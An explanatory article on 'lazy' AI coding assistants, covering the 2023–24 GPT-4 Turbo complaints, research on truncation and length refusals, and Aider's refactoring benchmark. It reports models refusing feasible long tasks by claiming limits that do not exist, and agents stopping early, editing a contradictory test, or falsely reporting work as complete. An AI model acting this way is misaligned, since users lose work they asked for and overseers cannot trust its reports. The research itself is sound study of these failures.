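# "Lazy" AI coding assistants: the GPT-4 Turbo complaints of 2023–2024 and premature stopping since

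## The complaints of late 2023 and OpenAI's response

Users call an AI coding assistant "lazy" when it leaves work unfinished, for example by leaving gaps in a program where the hard parts should be, ending a table after a few rows, or listing steps for the user to carry out instead of producing the result. The word caught on in late November 2023 among users of GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. In January 2024 it released a new version meant to reduce the problem, but it did not explain the cause. Users have since made similar complaints about newer coding assistants, including agents, which repeatedly call tools and read the results but sometimes stop before the job is done.

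"Lazy" is a slightly loaded metaphor, since it suggests a worker who could do the job but would rather not. Some of the reports do look like that, because the model produced the full answer once the user insisted. Others may involve only a limit on length. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model ends a reply.

### How a reply gets its length

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which splits into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!".

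A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. One of the possible tokens marks the end of the reply, and the software stops when it picks that token. Nobody sets the length of the answer beforehand, and in an ordinary chat no separate component checks the answer against the request. The model has to learn from its training where answers end, and if it learns this badly, it can stop before the task is finished.

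A reply can also end because it reaches the model's output limit, the maximum text it can write in one reply. This limit is easily confused with the context window, which is the total text the model can take into account at once. Both are measured in tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview*, a page of the company's technical documentation, gives a context window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,096. For the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI lists 8,192 for both. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore take in nearly sixteen times as much text as the original GPT-4, but could write only half as much in one reply.

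| | GPT-4 (standard version) | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Price per 1,000 input tokens | $0.03 | $0.01 |
| Price per 1,000 output tokens | $0.06 | $0.03 |

GPT-4 Turbo could take in roughly 96,000 words and write back about 3,000. If a developer pasted in a 10,000-token program and asked for all of it back with one correction, the answer would not fit in a single reply. The older model could not have accepted the file at all, and its 8,192 output tokens were a theoretical maximum because the prompt and the reply had to share the same window. These figures are for software developers, and OpenAI could set other limits inside its own products.

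Models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to shape how it responds, including its tone, what it declines to do and how long its answers are. A company can redo post-training without repeating pretraining, so two versions of a model with the same public name can behave quite differently. OpenAI therefore offers developers dated, fixed versions called snapshots, so that, in its words, "performance and behavior remain consistent". The snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview is dated 6 November, and a developer who requests it by name keeps getting the same model until OpenAI retires it.

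Snapshots are a feature of the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. Developers choose the snapshot, pay for every input and output token, and write the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses the model version and supplies a system prompt that users do not normally see. That prompt included the current date, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and it was not the same everywhere. In Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* (2023), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick attributed "shorter and more to-the-point answers" on mobile phones to a different style of prompt. A complaint about ChatGPT therefore concerns a combination of model, prompt and tools, any of which OpenAI could alter, while a complaint about a named API snapshot is much closer to being about the model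 alone.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the reports of late November

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its first developer conference, and opened a preview to all paying developers. It promised a more capable model at a third of GPT-4's price for input and half its price for output, and claimed that the model did better than earlier ones on "tasks that require the careful following of instructions". The lower prices later contributed to a suspicion that the company was saving money on answers. ChatGPT also moved to the new model. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, reported that ChatGPT with GPT-4 Turbo would draw on information up to April 2023, and *Generative AI as Development Platform*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the model "now underpins ChatGPT".

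Some users had already complained about GPT-4 in the summer, when OpenAI replaced the March snapshot with one from June. OpenAI responded by keeping the March version available for longer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* recalled. The November complaints were less about wrong answers than the earlier ones, and more about answers that left the work to the user. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* placed the refusals to complete tasks after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November.

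On 28 November, X user Rohit Krishnan posted a list of ChatGPT's failures, which Digital Trends reprinted. When he asked it to convert a file, he was told the file was too long. When he asked for a table, he got only the first three lines. He also could not get it to read a link or open a Python file. Krishnan thought OpenAI had made the model so safe that it had become "lazy and incompetent".

Mollick posted on the same day, and his case is more useful because he was repeating a sequence of data analyses he had run in July. He had used Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that writes and executes programs. GPT-4 "still knows what to do, but keeps telling me to do the work", he wrote. What had been one step now took many, and when his code needed fixing, ChatGPT explained the fix without making it.

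Programmers typically complained that ChatGPT left gaps in its code. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked for the video game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. ChatGPT gave him a program with placeholders and to-do notes to fill in, and kept inserting them after he told it to stop. Several other users replied with similar examples. Eric Hartford, whose case appears in International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*, asked for a streaming client (a program that displays a model's reply as it arrives) in the programming language Kotlin. ChatGPT gave him the steps for writing one, and when he explicitly asked for code, it gave him incomplete code. Hartford said that a few weeks earlier it would simply have written the program.

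These are individual posts, mostly about single conversations. A model's answers to the same prompt vary from one run to the next, people are more likely to post failures than successes, and a widely shared complaint leads others to look for the same problem. Mollick came closest to running a test, but he called it "anecdotal" himself. His comparison also could not separate the effect of the new model from that of any changes OpenAI had made to the system prompt or Code Interpreter between July and November. The posts show that ChatGPT was giving answers of this kind to several people who had not expected them, but not how often it did so or whether it did so more than before.

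Not everyone who called the model lazy meant the same thing, and some complained that its answers were too long. Nagpaul (2024), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, described Reddit users who had asked for a short summary and received an essay, and one who had demanded three or four sentences and got ten. In a December thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, a developer found gpt-4-1106-preview "wordier" than GPT-4, sometimes repetitive, and prone to stopping mid-sentence. The developer named a specific model snapshot, so at least some of the dissatisfaction concerned the API and cannot be attributed to ChatGPT's hidden prompt.

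### The December posts

OpenAI's first response came from an employee, who replied to Dobos and offered to pass examples on to the development team and share any news. The ChatGPT account on X officially acknowledged the complaints on 8 December UTC, the evening of 7 December in the United States. OpenAI (2023) wrote that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional", adding that model behaviour "can be unpredictable" and that the company was looking into a fix.

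This puzzled people. If nothing had changed, how could the model have got worse? One user asked for an explanation fit for a five-year-old. Another had already found a workaround and shared it under the post: he told ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed the entire text written out, and it obliged. (That is one person's word, but if it is accurate, the model was able to write the full answer all along.)

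OpenAI addressed the puzzle in a follow-up the same day, which the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced. The company wrote that differences in behaviour can be subtle, so that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and staff may take a long time to notice the pattern. It was not suggesting that the model "has somehow changed itself". On this account, the November version could have had the fault from the start, and users could have taken a few weeks to run into it.

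Other posts in the thread said that separate training runs, even on the same data, can produce chat models that differ in personality, writing style, readiness to refuse and test performance. The Decoder quoted the company as calling the making of these models an "artisanal, multi-person effort" rather than a "clean industrial process". On 9 December the account added that OpenAI tests each new model on fixed evaluations and in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results, before judging whether it is an improvement "for real users".

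These remarks explain how OpenAI could have missed a fault like this. A new version can do better on average in an A/B test and still do worse on a small class of requests, such as long coding tasks. But OpenAI was describing a possibility. It did not say that it had reproduced the behaviour, and it did not specify which prompts were affected or how the November model had scored against its predecessor.

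The ChatGPT account's first post dated the last update to 11 November, which is also a little odd. The API snapshot is dated five days earlier, 6 November, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have no entry for 11 November. So the public does not know what OpenAI changed in ChatGPT that day, and the denial covers only the weeks after it.

Press reports got OpenAI's statement wrong in several ways, and some of the errors still circulate. Blake, in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’*, blamed the laziness on the lack of updates. Tom’s Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* (2024) said ChatGPT had become lazy "after an update", but OpenAI had claimed neither. Nagpaul attributed the December posts to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but they came from the ChatGPT account.

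### The January release and Altman's post

OpenAI released its first attempt at a fix, a new snapshot called gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. In a short passage of *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), the company wrote that the model "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly than the previous preview model" and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", in which a task is left unfinished. The snapshot also fixed an unrelated bug in the handling of non-English text. OpenAI said that over 70% of requests from its GPT-4 API customers had already moved to GPT-4 Turbo, which gives some idea of how many developers the problem could have affected.

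That clause about the model not completing a task is also the closest OpenAI came to defining laziness. It is broad enough to cover the three-line table, the placeholders in Dobos's game and Hartford's list of steps.

Most of the announcement concerns embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search, and OpenAI published benchmark scores for these. The smaller new model averaged 44.0% on a test of multilingual retrieval, up from 31.4% for its predecessor. But OpenAI did not publish how often the November or January model left tasks incomplete, and it named no test that it had used to measure laziness. It also did not disclose the cause or what it had changed. The remedy may have been more post-training on complete answers, or something else. OpenAI described the release as "intended to reduce" laziness, and outsiders had to find out for themselves whether it did.

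It is also unclear who received the new model. Developers who had written gpt-4-1106-preview into their software stayed on the old model until they changed the name. For developers who wanted automatic updates, OpenAI introduced an alias, gpt-4-turbo-preview, that would always point to the latest preview. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether ChatGPT users would get the new model. TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* warned that the fix applied only to the GPT-4 Turbo preview, so paying ChatGPT users might keep noticing problems.

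On 4 February, Altman joked on X that GPT-4 had made a slow start on its new year's resolutions but "should now be much less lazy ..." He gave no details, and the public case that ChatGPT had improved rested on his post alone. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Nagpaul, and Tom's Guide conceded that how the company had tackled the problem "isn't obvious". Between the launch of custom chatbots on 6 November and a test of a memory feature on 13 February, OpenAI's log of changes to ChatGPT lists a wider release of voice conversations, an online store for the custom chatbots and a subscription for teams, but no new GPT-4 model and no fix for laziness.

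Some developers were unconvinced. In *GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy"*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that ChatGPT did only part of a task and replaced the rest with an ellipsis, even when told not to be lazy. Another replied that the same had been "true with the previous gpt-4 preview model as well", and that repeatedly having to ask for the complete code was "really frustrating".

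## Kinds of unfinished work, and how they differ

The failures that users call lazy can have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a higher output limit helps when a reply is cut off at the limit, but not when the model ends its reply after a few hundred tokens. At least eight kinds are worth distinguishing.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | A comment stands where the requested code should be | A game whose collision function contains only "add logic here" |
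| Truncation chosen by the model | The model ends its reply before the requested content is complete, with room left to continue | A request for fifty rows gets three rows and an ellipsis |
| Truncation forced by the output limit | The reply reaches the limit before the requested content is complete | A 10,000-token program breaks off at token 4,096 |
| Refusal on grounds of length | The model declines the task, or the full version of it, because of its size | The model replies that a file is too long to convert |
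| Partial compliance | The reply carries out some parts of a multi-part request and omits others | A request for a function, tests and documentation gets only the function |
| Early termination | An agent ends its own run with required work undone and budget left | An agent with twelve modules to fix repairs four and ends the run |
| Non-finish | An agent never declares the task done, and a limit or an error stops it | An agent asks whether to proceed, gets no answer and times out |
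| False completion claim | The model reports that work is finished when it is not | An agent says it reviewed every file but opened only half of them |

The kinds overlap. In the same job, an agent can leave placeholders in its code, stop early and report that everything works.

### Short and partial replies

Chosen and forced truncation usually end differently. An output limit cuts a reply off wherever the tokens run out, often in the middle of a sentence or a line of code. A model that ends its own reply usually finishes the sentence first, and may offer to continue. The developer who reported in December 2023 that gpt-4-1106-preview stopped mid-sentence may therefore have hit the output limit, but Krishnan's three-line table was far too short to have reached it.

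Partial compliance is harder to spot, because the reply can be long and polished. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, use "laziness" for both truncation and partial compliance. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, and it gave five. When they asked for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words. With an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, it wrote 988 words for the essay, but its answer about the challenges was slightly shorter than before. Ma and Liu used only three prompts, and they increased the randomness of the model's word choice when they added the instruction, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

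Ma and Liu also cite Harada and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's chance of following every instruction in a prompt falls roughly exponentially as the number of instructions grows. Likewise, a model that meets each of ten independent instructions 90% of the time will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Partial compliance can therefore result from ordinary errors, without any tendency to stop early.

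### Refusals on grounds of length

In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse a task because it is long. They used 360 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covering question answering, summaries, reasoning and creative writing. They combined each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and with instructions to write exactly, at most or at least that length. They gave the resulting 10,800 requests to 26 models.

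The researchers distinguished two forms of refusal. In a "Direct Refusal", the model declines and writes almost nothing of what the user requested. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, replied, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a "Refusal with Attempt", the model describes the full task as impossible or impractical but writes part of it, such as an outline or an opening chapter. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, described an 8,192-word piece as too much for one response, then began the story.

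To find these cases, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I apologize", "I'm unable to" and "exceeds the capacity". If a reply contained one, they counted it as a Direct Refusal when it was under 100 words and as a Refusal with Attempt when it was longer. For requests to write exactly a given length, they found the following:

| Requested length | Refusals on grounds of length |
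|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 words | Negligible for all models |
| 2,048 words | A few Refusals with Attempt |
| 4,096 words | Under 5% for most models; more from o1-mini, in both forms |
| 8,192 words | Over 10% on average; close to 50% for o1-mini (mostly Refusal with Attempt) and o3-mini (mostly Direct Refusal) |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models from Chinese developers, also refused much more often at 8,192 words. Meta's Llama models had the lowest rates at every length.

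The method is crude, since it would count a story as a refusal if a character said "I'm sorry" and would miss a model that quietly substituted an outline. The near-zero rates at shorter lengths suggest that false alarms were rare, but the method probably missed some refusals.

The models' output limits don't explain some of the refusals. Even at a generous two tokens per word, a 2,048-word text takes 4,096 tokens, which Zhang and colleagues say is well below what the tested models could write. They also doubt that o1-mini and o3-mini lacked the ability, because these models were otherwise better than most at writing long texts to a given length. o3-mini's English replies were on average within 4% of the target at 4,096 words, but 80% short at 8,192. This suggests that o3-mini could have written more, but doesn't prove that it could have written all 8,192 words.

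Most of the missing text was left out without a refusal. GPT-4o's English replies were on average 46% too short when 2,048 words were requested and 75% too short at 4,096, though it rarely refused at either length. Counting only refusals would greatly understate the problem.

### Agents that stop early or never finish

An agent's work can be left unfinished with or without the agent ending the run. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can build a complete Python library without help, starting from an empty folder and a written specification. It classifies a run as Early Termination if the agent called the "finish" command in fewer than 100 turns, and as Non-Finish if the agent never called it. GPT-5's runs were often Non-Finish because it paused to ask something like "should I proceed?" A user could have answered in a few seconds, but the test had no user, so the work stopped.

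The 100-turn threshold is only a proxy for unfinished work, since an agent could in principle complete a small library in 80 turns. This probably made little difference, because no agent passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries.

A false completion claim is a fault in the agent's report, and it can follow any amount of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count a final response as overclaiming when it asserts an action or a level of completion that the agent's own records contradict, so an agent that openly reports half-finished work does not overclaim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent can also do a job successfully and still describe it inaccurately.

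### What falls outside the category

A model may also decline because it judges a request harmful. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl et al., 2024) separates refusals of this kind from those in which the model lacks the means to comply, such as access to a file. Neither is the kind of unfinished work that concerns users who complain of laziness. ChatGPT may have failed to read Krishnan's link because it had no working tool for opening web pages.

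Refusals on grounds of length are easy to confuse with these, because the model often cites a limit that does not exist. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, sorts refusals by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the provider's rules, or ethics. By that scheme, a reply that 8,192 words exceed "the capacity of a single response" would count as a claim of inability, even if the model could write that much. Li and colleagues judge compliance separately, by what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse.

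AI safety researchers use the term sandbagging for cases where a model deliberately performs below its ability for some purpose, such as appearing less capable in a test. A short answer alone is not evidence of sandbagging. Smyth and colleagues note that studies of strategic deception typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide. The agents in their own study had neither and still misreported their work.

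Sometimes the user wanted a short answer. OpenAI's help page on response length describes how developers can get one using token caps, verbosity settings, written instructions and stop sequences (pieces of text that end the reply when the model produces them). A cap set too low causes forced truncation, but the developer chose that cap. Without instructions, a model has to guess how much detail the user wants. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presents the company's guidelines for model behaviour, includes the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Thoroughness and efficiency can conflict, so some complaints will be matters of taste.

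### Three tests

Three questions settle most cases.

**Was the work within the model's ability and budget?** The budget is the output limit for a single reply, and for an agent also its context window, time and permitted number of turns. You can often check whether the work fitted the budget with arithmetic. Ability is harder to establish. A full answer on a second attempt is good evidence, as with the user who told ChatGPT he had no fingers, but one success does not show that the model could do the work reliably. Smyth and colleagues chose review tasks whose files all fitted in each model's context window, so a lack of room could not explain why an agent left some unopened.

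**Did the user ask for all of it?** Users who write "fix this bug" haven't asked for the whole program back, unlike those who write "give me the complete file." Where the wording is unclear, the user's purpose usually helps. A user needs every function to run a program, but may prefer a sketch when trying to understand an algorithm.

Unfinished replies differ in whether they identify what is missing. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete reviews into admissions, which disclose the gap; omissions, which do not mention it; and overclaims, which assert that the review was complete. An admission can still be annoying, but the user knows what remains to be done. A placeholder is usually an admission too, though a weak one if it appears hundreds of lines into a program that the model presented as finished.

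An incomplete reply is the kind of unfinished work users complained about if the work was feasible and the user wanted all of it. This is true even if the assistant says what it left out, though whether it does so determines how much harm the gap is likely to do.

### Hard cases

If a programmer asks for a bug fix in a 900-line file, the model might return a diff, a standard format that lists the changed lines with a little of the surrounding text. This is a complete answer even though it omits nearly all of the file, because a program can apply the diff to the original to produce the full corrected version. A comment such as "rest of the code unchanged" is less useful, since someone has to work out which lines it stands for. If the user explicitly asked for the full file, however, even a correct diff only partly follows the request.

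When a user asks for a 2,000-row table, a script that generates it may be the only workable answer. At 20 tokens per row, the table would take 40,000 tokens, nearly ten times GPT-4 Turbo's output limit. If the rows follow a rule, such as a list of dates and weekdays, the script produces the whole table. If each row needs a judgement, such as whether a customer's comment is a complaint, a script that leaves this step blank omits the main work. It also matters whether the model could have run the script itself. In November 2023, Mollick complained that ChatGPT had the tool to do the job but left it to him.

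An agent that stops at an impossible step and says so has done the right thing. Stopping can also be sensible when a run has become hopeless or too expensive. *Truthgate* (2026) reports a small experiment with impossible tasks. A coding agent based on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, had to repair faulty programs, but the researchers had added a test that contradicted the existing ones, so no legitimate repair could pass them all. In the first version, the agent reported "not done" in three of 12 runs and "done" in the other nine. In all nine it had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report, but a label based only on its actions had counted these as false claims. When the researchers put the tests off limits and told the agent to say if they could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.

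The agent hid no failures in 36 runs, which is encouraging, but the runs covered only one small model and simple tasks. Admissions of failure also look fairly trustworthy in *AgentSWE* (2026), which examines whether coding agents can build other agents to a user's requirements. Nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the builder had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

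An agent that stops with work undone and reports success has made a false completion claim, but it may have done a lot of work. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues examined, a user wanted changes added to a pull request, a proposed set of code changes awaiting approval. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". It corrected the mistake after the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts. The task was feasible and the report was false, but "careless" would describe this agent better than "lazy".

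### Why "lazy" does not establish a motive

A model's output can look lazy when the model has miscounted its words rather than tried to save effort. Zhang and colleagues asked models to state the word count at the end of each text, and the stated counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the real counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small model from a Chinese developer, gave counts that matched the instructions even when the length of its text did not.

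Researchers' labels can also imply more than their measurements show. *LIFEBENCH* calls the refusals "lazy strategies", but Zhang and colleagues suspect that they are a by-product of safety training. They also found refusals in a base model, which has had no post-training, so safety training cannot be the whole explanation. *NL2Repo-Bench* equates early termination with "overconfidence" and non-finish with a "lack of agency", although it measured only whether and when the agent called "finish".

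Smyth and colleagues more carefully leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming. They suggest that training may have rewarded reports that merely looked successful. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it claimed, and so never had to learn the difference between claiming work and doing it. They did not test either explanation, and both would lead to the same false report.

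## Measuring placeholder code: the Aider refactoring benchmark

The posts of late 2023 did not show how often GPT-4 Turbo skipped code it could have written, and OpenAI published no figures. Paul Gauthier set out to measure one kind of unfinished work, placeholder code. He develops Aider, an open-source tool that sends a programmer's request and files to a language model, then writes the model's changes into the files. Aider uses the API, so Gauthier controlled the model snapshot and the prompt.

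Placeholders can do more damage in a tool like Aider than in a chat. If the model writes a comment where a function should be, Aider may replace working code with the comment.

Gauthier already tested models on 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. Most of the exercises need only a few dozen lines of code. The ones where it was lazy had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. He therefore built a second test from refactoring jobs in large files and published it on 21 December 2023 in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

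### How the test detects missing code

Gauthier wrote a script that searched nine popular open-source Python projects for methods to use in the benchmark. (A method is a function that belongs to a class, which bundles data with the functions that work on it.) Each method had to be fairly long, belong to a class containing at least twice as much code as the method itself, and make no use of `self`, the parameter through which a method reaches the rest of its object. Methods that don't use `self` work just as well outside their class. The script found 89 such methods, and the task for each was to move it out of its class.

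The code the model must write is already in the prompt, so the task is close to cut and paste. That makes it a good test of laziness, since a model that leaves a placeholder can't have done so because it didn't know what code to write.

In Gauthier's example, the method is `_set_csrf_cookie` and the class is `CsrfViewMiddleware`, part of the web framework Django that protects sites against forged requests. The model has to turn the method into a standalone function of the same name, then change every call from `self._set_csrf_cookie` to plain `_set_csrf_cookie`. A lazy model might write this:

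```python
def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):
    # ... include original method body ...
    pass
```

To catch such replies, the test counts nodes in the program's syntax tree. Python builds this tree when it reads a program, with a node for each element of the code. The line `total = price + tax`, for example, has nodes for the assignment, the addition and each of the three names. Python discards comments, so a model cannot make up for missing code with a long comment. The function above has five nodes, while the methods Gauthier chose have at least 100, and many have 250 or more.

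| What the test checks | Result for the lazy function above |
|---|---|
| The file is valid Python | Pass (`pass` is a legal instruction to do nothing) |
| The function exists outside the class | Pass |
| The function has about as many nodes as the original method | Fail |
| The class is still there, and smaller by about the size of the method | Pass, if the model deleted the method |

This reply fails only the node count check. If the model had left out the word `pass`, the function would have had no body and the reply would have failed the first check too.

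The test never runs the refactored program. A model that moved the method but did not update the calls would probably pass, since each call differs by only a node or two. A model that made a small copying error might also pass. Gauthier says it is "not a rigorous test that the refactor was performed correctly", but he uses it as a sanity check that the model moved the code without leaving any out. He found that the results correlated well with other signs of laziness, such as new comments containing an ellipsis.

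### Two ways to write an edit

A model working through Aider does not edit files itself. It writes out its changes as text in an agreed layout, the edit format, and Aider applies them. Until December 2023 Aider mainly asked GPT-4 for search/replace blocks, in which the model quotes a passage from the file and then writes the passage that should take its place. Gauthier's new alternative was the unified diff, a layout that programmers see every day because the version-control program Git uses it to display changes. This one raises a delivery charge:

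```diff
@@ -12,3 +12,3 @@
 def total(prices):
     # add delivery
-    return sum(prices) + 5
+    return sum(prices) + 8
```

A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and lines that start with a space stay as they are. The header shows that the change covers three lines starting at line 12, both before and after the edit. GPT-4 was terrible at line numbers, according to Aider, so Gauthier told it to leave them out. Aider instead searches the file for the unchanged and minus lines and replaces them with the unchanged and plus lines.

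So Aider treats a unified diff as a search and replace. Both formats contain the same information, and the diff doesn't reduce how much the model has to write. To move a method in either format, the model normally has to write it twice, once as text to remove and once as text to add.

Gauthier suggests that diffs might still help because they lead the model to write as if for a program rather than a person. People usually feed diffs to patch, a fairly rigid program that can't act on a remark such as "add the rest here". A model that has seen many diffs in training may therefore be more exact and less informal when writing one than when it seems to be talking to a person. This is plausible, but he did not test it separately.

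Gauthier did test two other parts of the design. Aider's prompt tells the model to write what he calls high-level diffs, which replace a whole function even if only a few of its lines change. Without that instruction, editing errors rose by 30–50%. Aider also accepts diffs with common mistakes, such as a missing plus sign, a forgotten comment or lost indentation. When he turned this off, editing errors on the Exercism exercises rose ninefold. Both experiments measured whether Aider could apply the diffs, so they don't show why the model wrote fewer placeholders.

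### The November model's results

Gauthier ran gpt-4-1106-preview, the snapshot behind the complaints, in both formats. He also ran gpt-4-0613, the older GPT-4 from June 2023.

| | Search/replace | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| November GPT-4 Turbo, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| November GPT-4 Turbo, tasks with lazy comments | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| June GPT-4, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

The "3X less lazy" in the title refers to the fall from 12 tasks to four. These counts are so small that two fewer tasks in the first and two more in the second would have made them ten and six, a ratio of less than two. But the rise in the pass rate, from about 18 tasks to 54, is much too large to be due to chance.

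The two measures also don't correspond closely. With search/replace, the model failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments on only 12, so at least 59 of the failures involved no such comment. With unified diffs, the model passed 36 more tasks, and avoiding lazy comments could account for at most 12 of them. The other 24 or more most likely came from edits that Aider could now apply. The score therefore measures the whole job of reading a large file, copying a method exactly and writing the change in the right layout, and a model can fail at it for reasons other than laziness.

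On the other hand, the count of lazy comments may be too low. A search for ellipses would miss cases where a model drops half a method without leaving a comment, or leaves a comment without an ellipsis. Some of the 59 failures may have been omissions of this kind, though Gauthier gives no breakdown.

### Comparing the June and November models

The June and November models scored about the same, but 28% of the tasks had files too large for the June model's 8,192-token context window, so it could score at most 72%. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the complaints about the November model were overdone.

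On the tasks that fitted, about 64 of the 89, the June model passed 36% with search/replace and 82% with unified diffs. Aider gives no score for the November model on those 64 tasks, but the model's overall results limit what it could be. With search/replace, the November model passed 18 tasks in total, so its rate on the 64 was at most about 28%, below the June model's 36%. With unified diffs, it could have matched the June model on those 64 only if it failed nearly all of the 25 tasks with larger files.

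The older June model was probably better at this job whenever the file fitted in its context window. This gives the complaints limited support, because the search/replace gap could be as small as five tasks and Gauthier did not report how many lazy comments the June model left. It may have done better by writing cleaner edits rather than by leaving fewer of those comments. The November model's bigger window also let it work on the 25 files that were too large for the June model.

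### Tips, missing hands and other appeals

By December, users were sharing prompts meant to shame or bribe the model into finishing, such as claiming to have no fingers. Gauthier combined several of these appeals in one prompt, telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma". The model's scores fell in both edit formats.

He doesn't say how far the score fell, and because the prompt combined four appeals, we can't tell which of them lowered it. The pass rate also measures placeholders only indirectly. The appeals might have reduced placeholders but made the model worse at formatting its edits, which would still have lowered the score. The appeals made results worse for Aider users, but the story about the fingers could still have worked as its author described in an ordinary chat, where formatting matters less.

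Gauthier also tried keeping the old format and telling the model that it was tireless and diligent. He tested other edit formats too, based on line numbers and on OpenAI's function calls, which return the model's output as structured data in a notation called JSON. Unified diffs, which changed the layout of the answer and made no plea for effort, beat all of these "by a wide margin". In JSON, the model had to put backslashes before quotation marks and other special characters in the code, and it often got these wrong, which broke the program.

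### The January and April 2024 releases

OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, the snapshot intended to reduce laziness, five weeks after Gauthier published his test. He ran it through the same tasks and reported the results in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, though in the text he wrote only that the new model "seems lazier". The January model did worse than the November one with unified diffs but better with search/replace blocks, although still not as well as either model did with unified diffs.

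Gauthier gave more weight to unified diffs, which makes sense for choosing a model for Aider, since GPT-4 Turbo worked best in that format. Diffs are less clearly the right test of OpenAI's claim, because most people who complained about ChatGPT had asked for code in plain conversation. If Gauthier is right that diffs make the model write as if for a program, search/replace blocks may be closer to what those users saw, and the January model had improved in that format. A user of the AI code editor Cursor repeated his verdict in a forum thread, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, without mentioning the search/replace result.

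The next snapshot, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, came out on 9 April. In Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), Gauthier reported that it passed 34% of the refactoring tasks, which he said made it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin". On the short Exercism exercises it scored 62%, against 63–66% for earlier GPT-4 models, a difference he thought was probably noise. The model had lost little or nothing on small jobs, so the problem was specific to large files and long edits. Aider kept the November snapshot as its default.

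Later figures complicate both verdicts. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which Gauthier last updated in April 2025, lists the results for all three snapshots, along with the share of tasks on which the model kept to the edit format:

| GPT-4 Turbo snapshot | Edit format | Tasks completed | Edits in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Unified diffs | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | Unified diffs | 33.7% | 47.2% |
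| April 2024 | Unified diffs | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| April 2024 | Search/replace | 21.4% | 6.8% |

(A model can complete a task despite a badly formed edit, because Aider tolerates some faults and asks for a new version when it can't apply a diff.)

The January and April models score about the same here. The November snapshot, a fixed model, scores 50.6%, nine tasks fewer than the 61% Gauthier reported in December 2023. Aider gives no explanation, but the model's answers vary from run to run, and Gauthier may have changed Aider's prompts or its handling of diffs between the two results. The gap between the November and January models is larger, at 15 tasks, but not large enough to settle whether they really differ. With only 89 tasks, chance alone gives a score of 34% a margin of error of about ten points in either direction.

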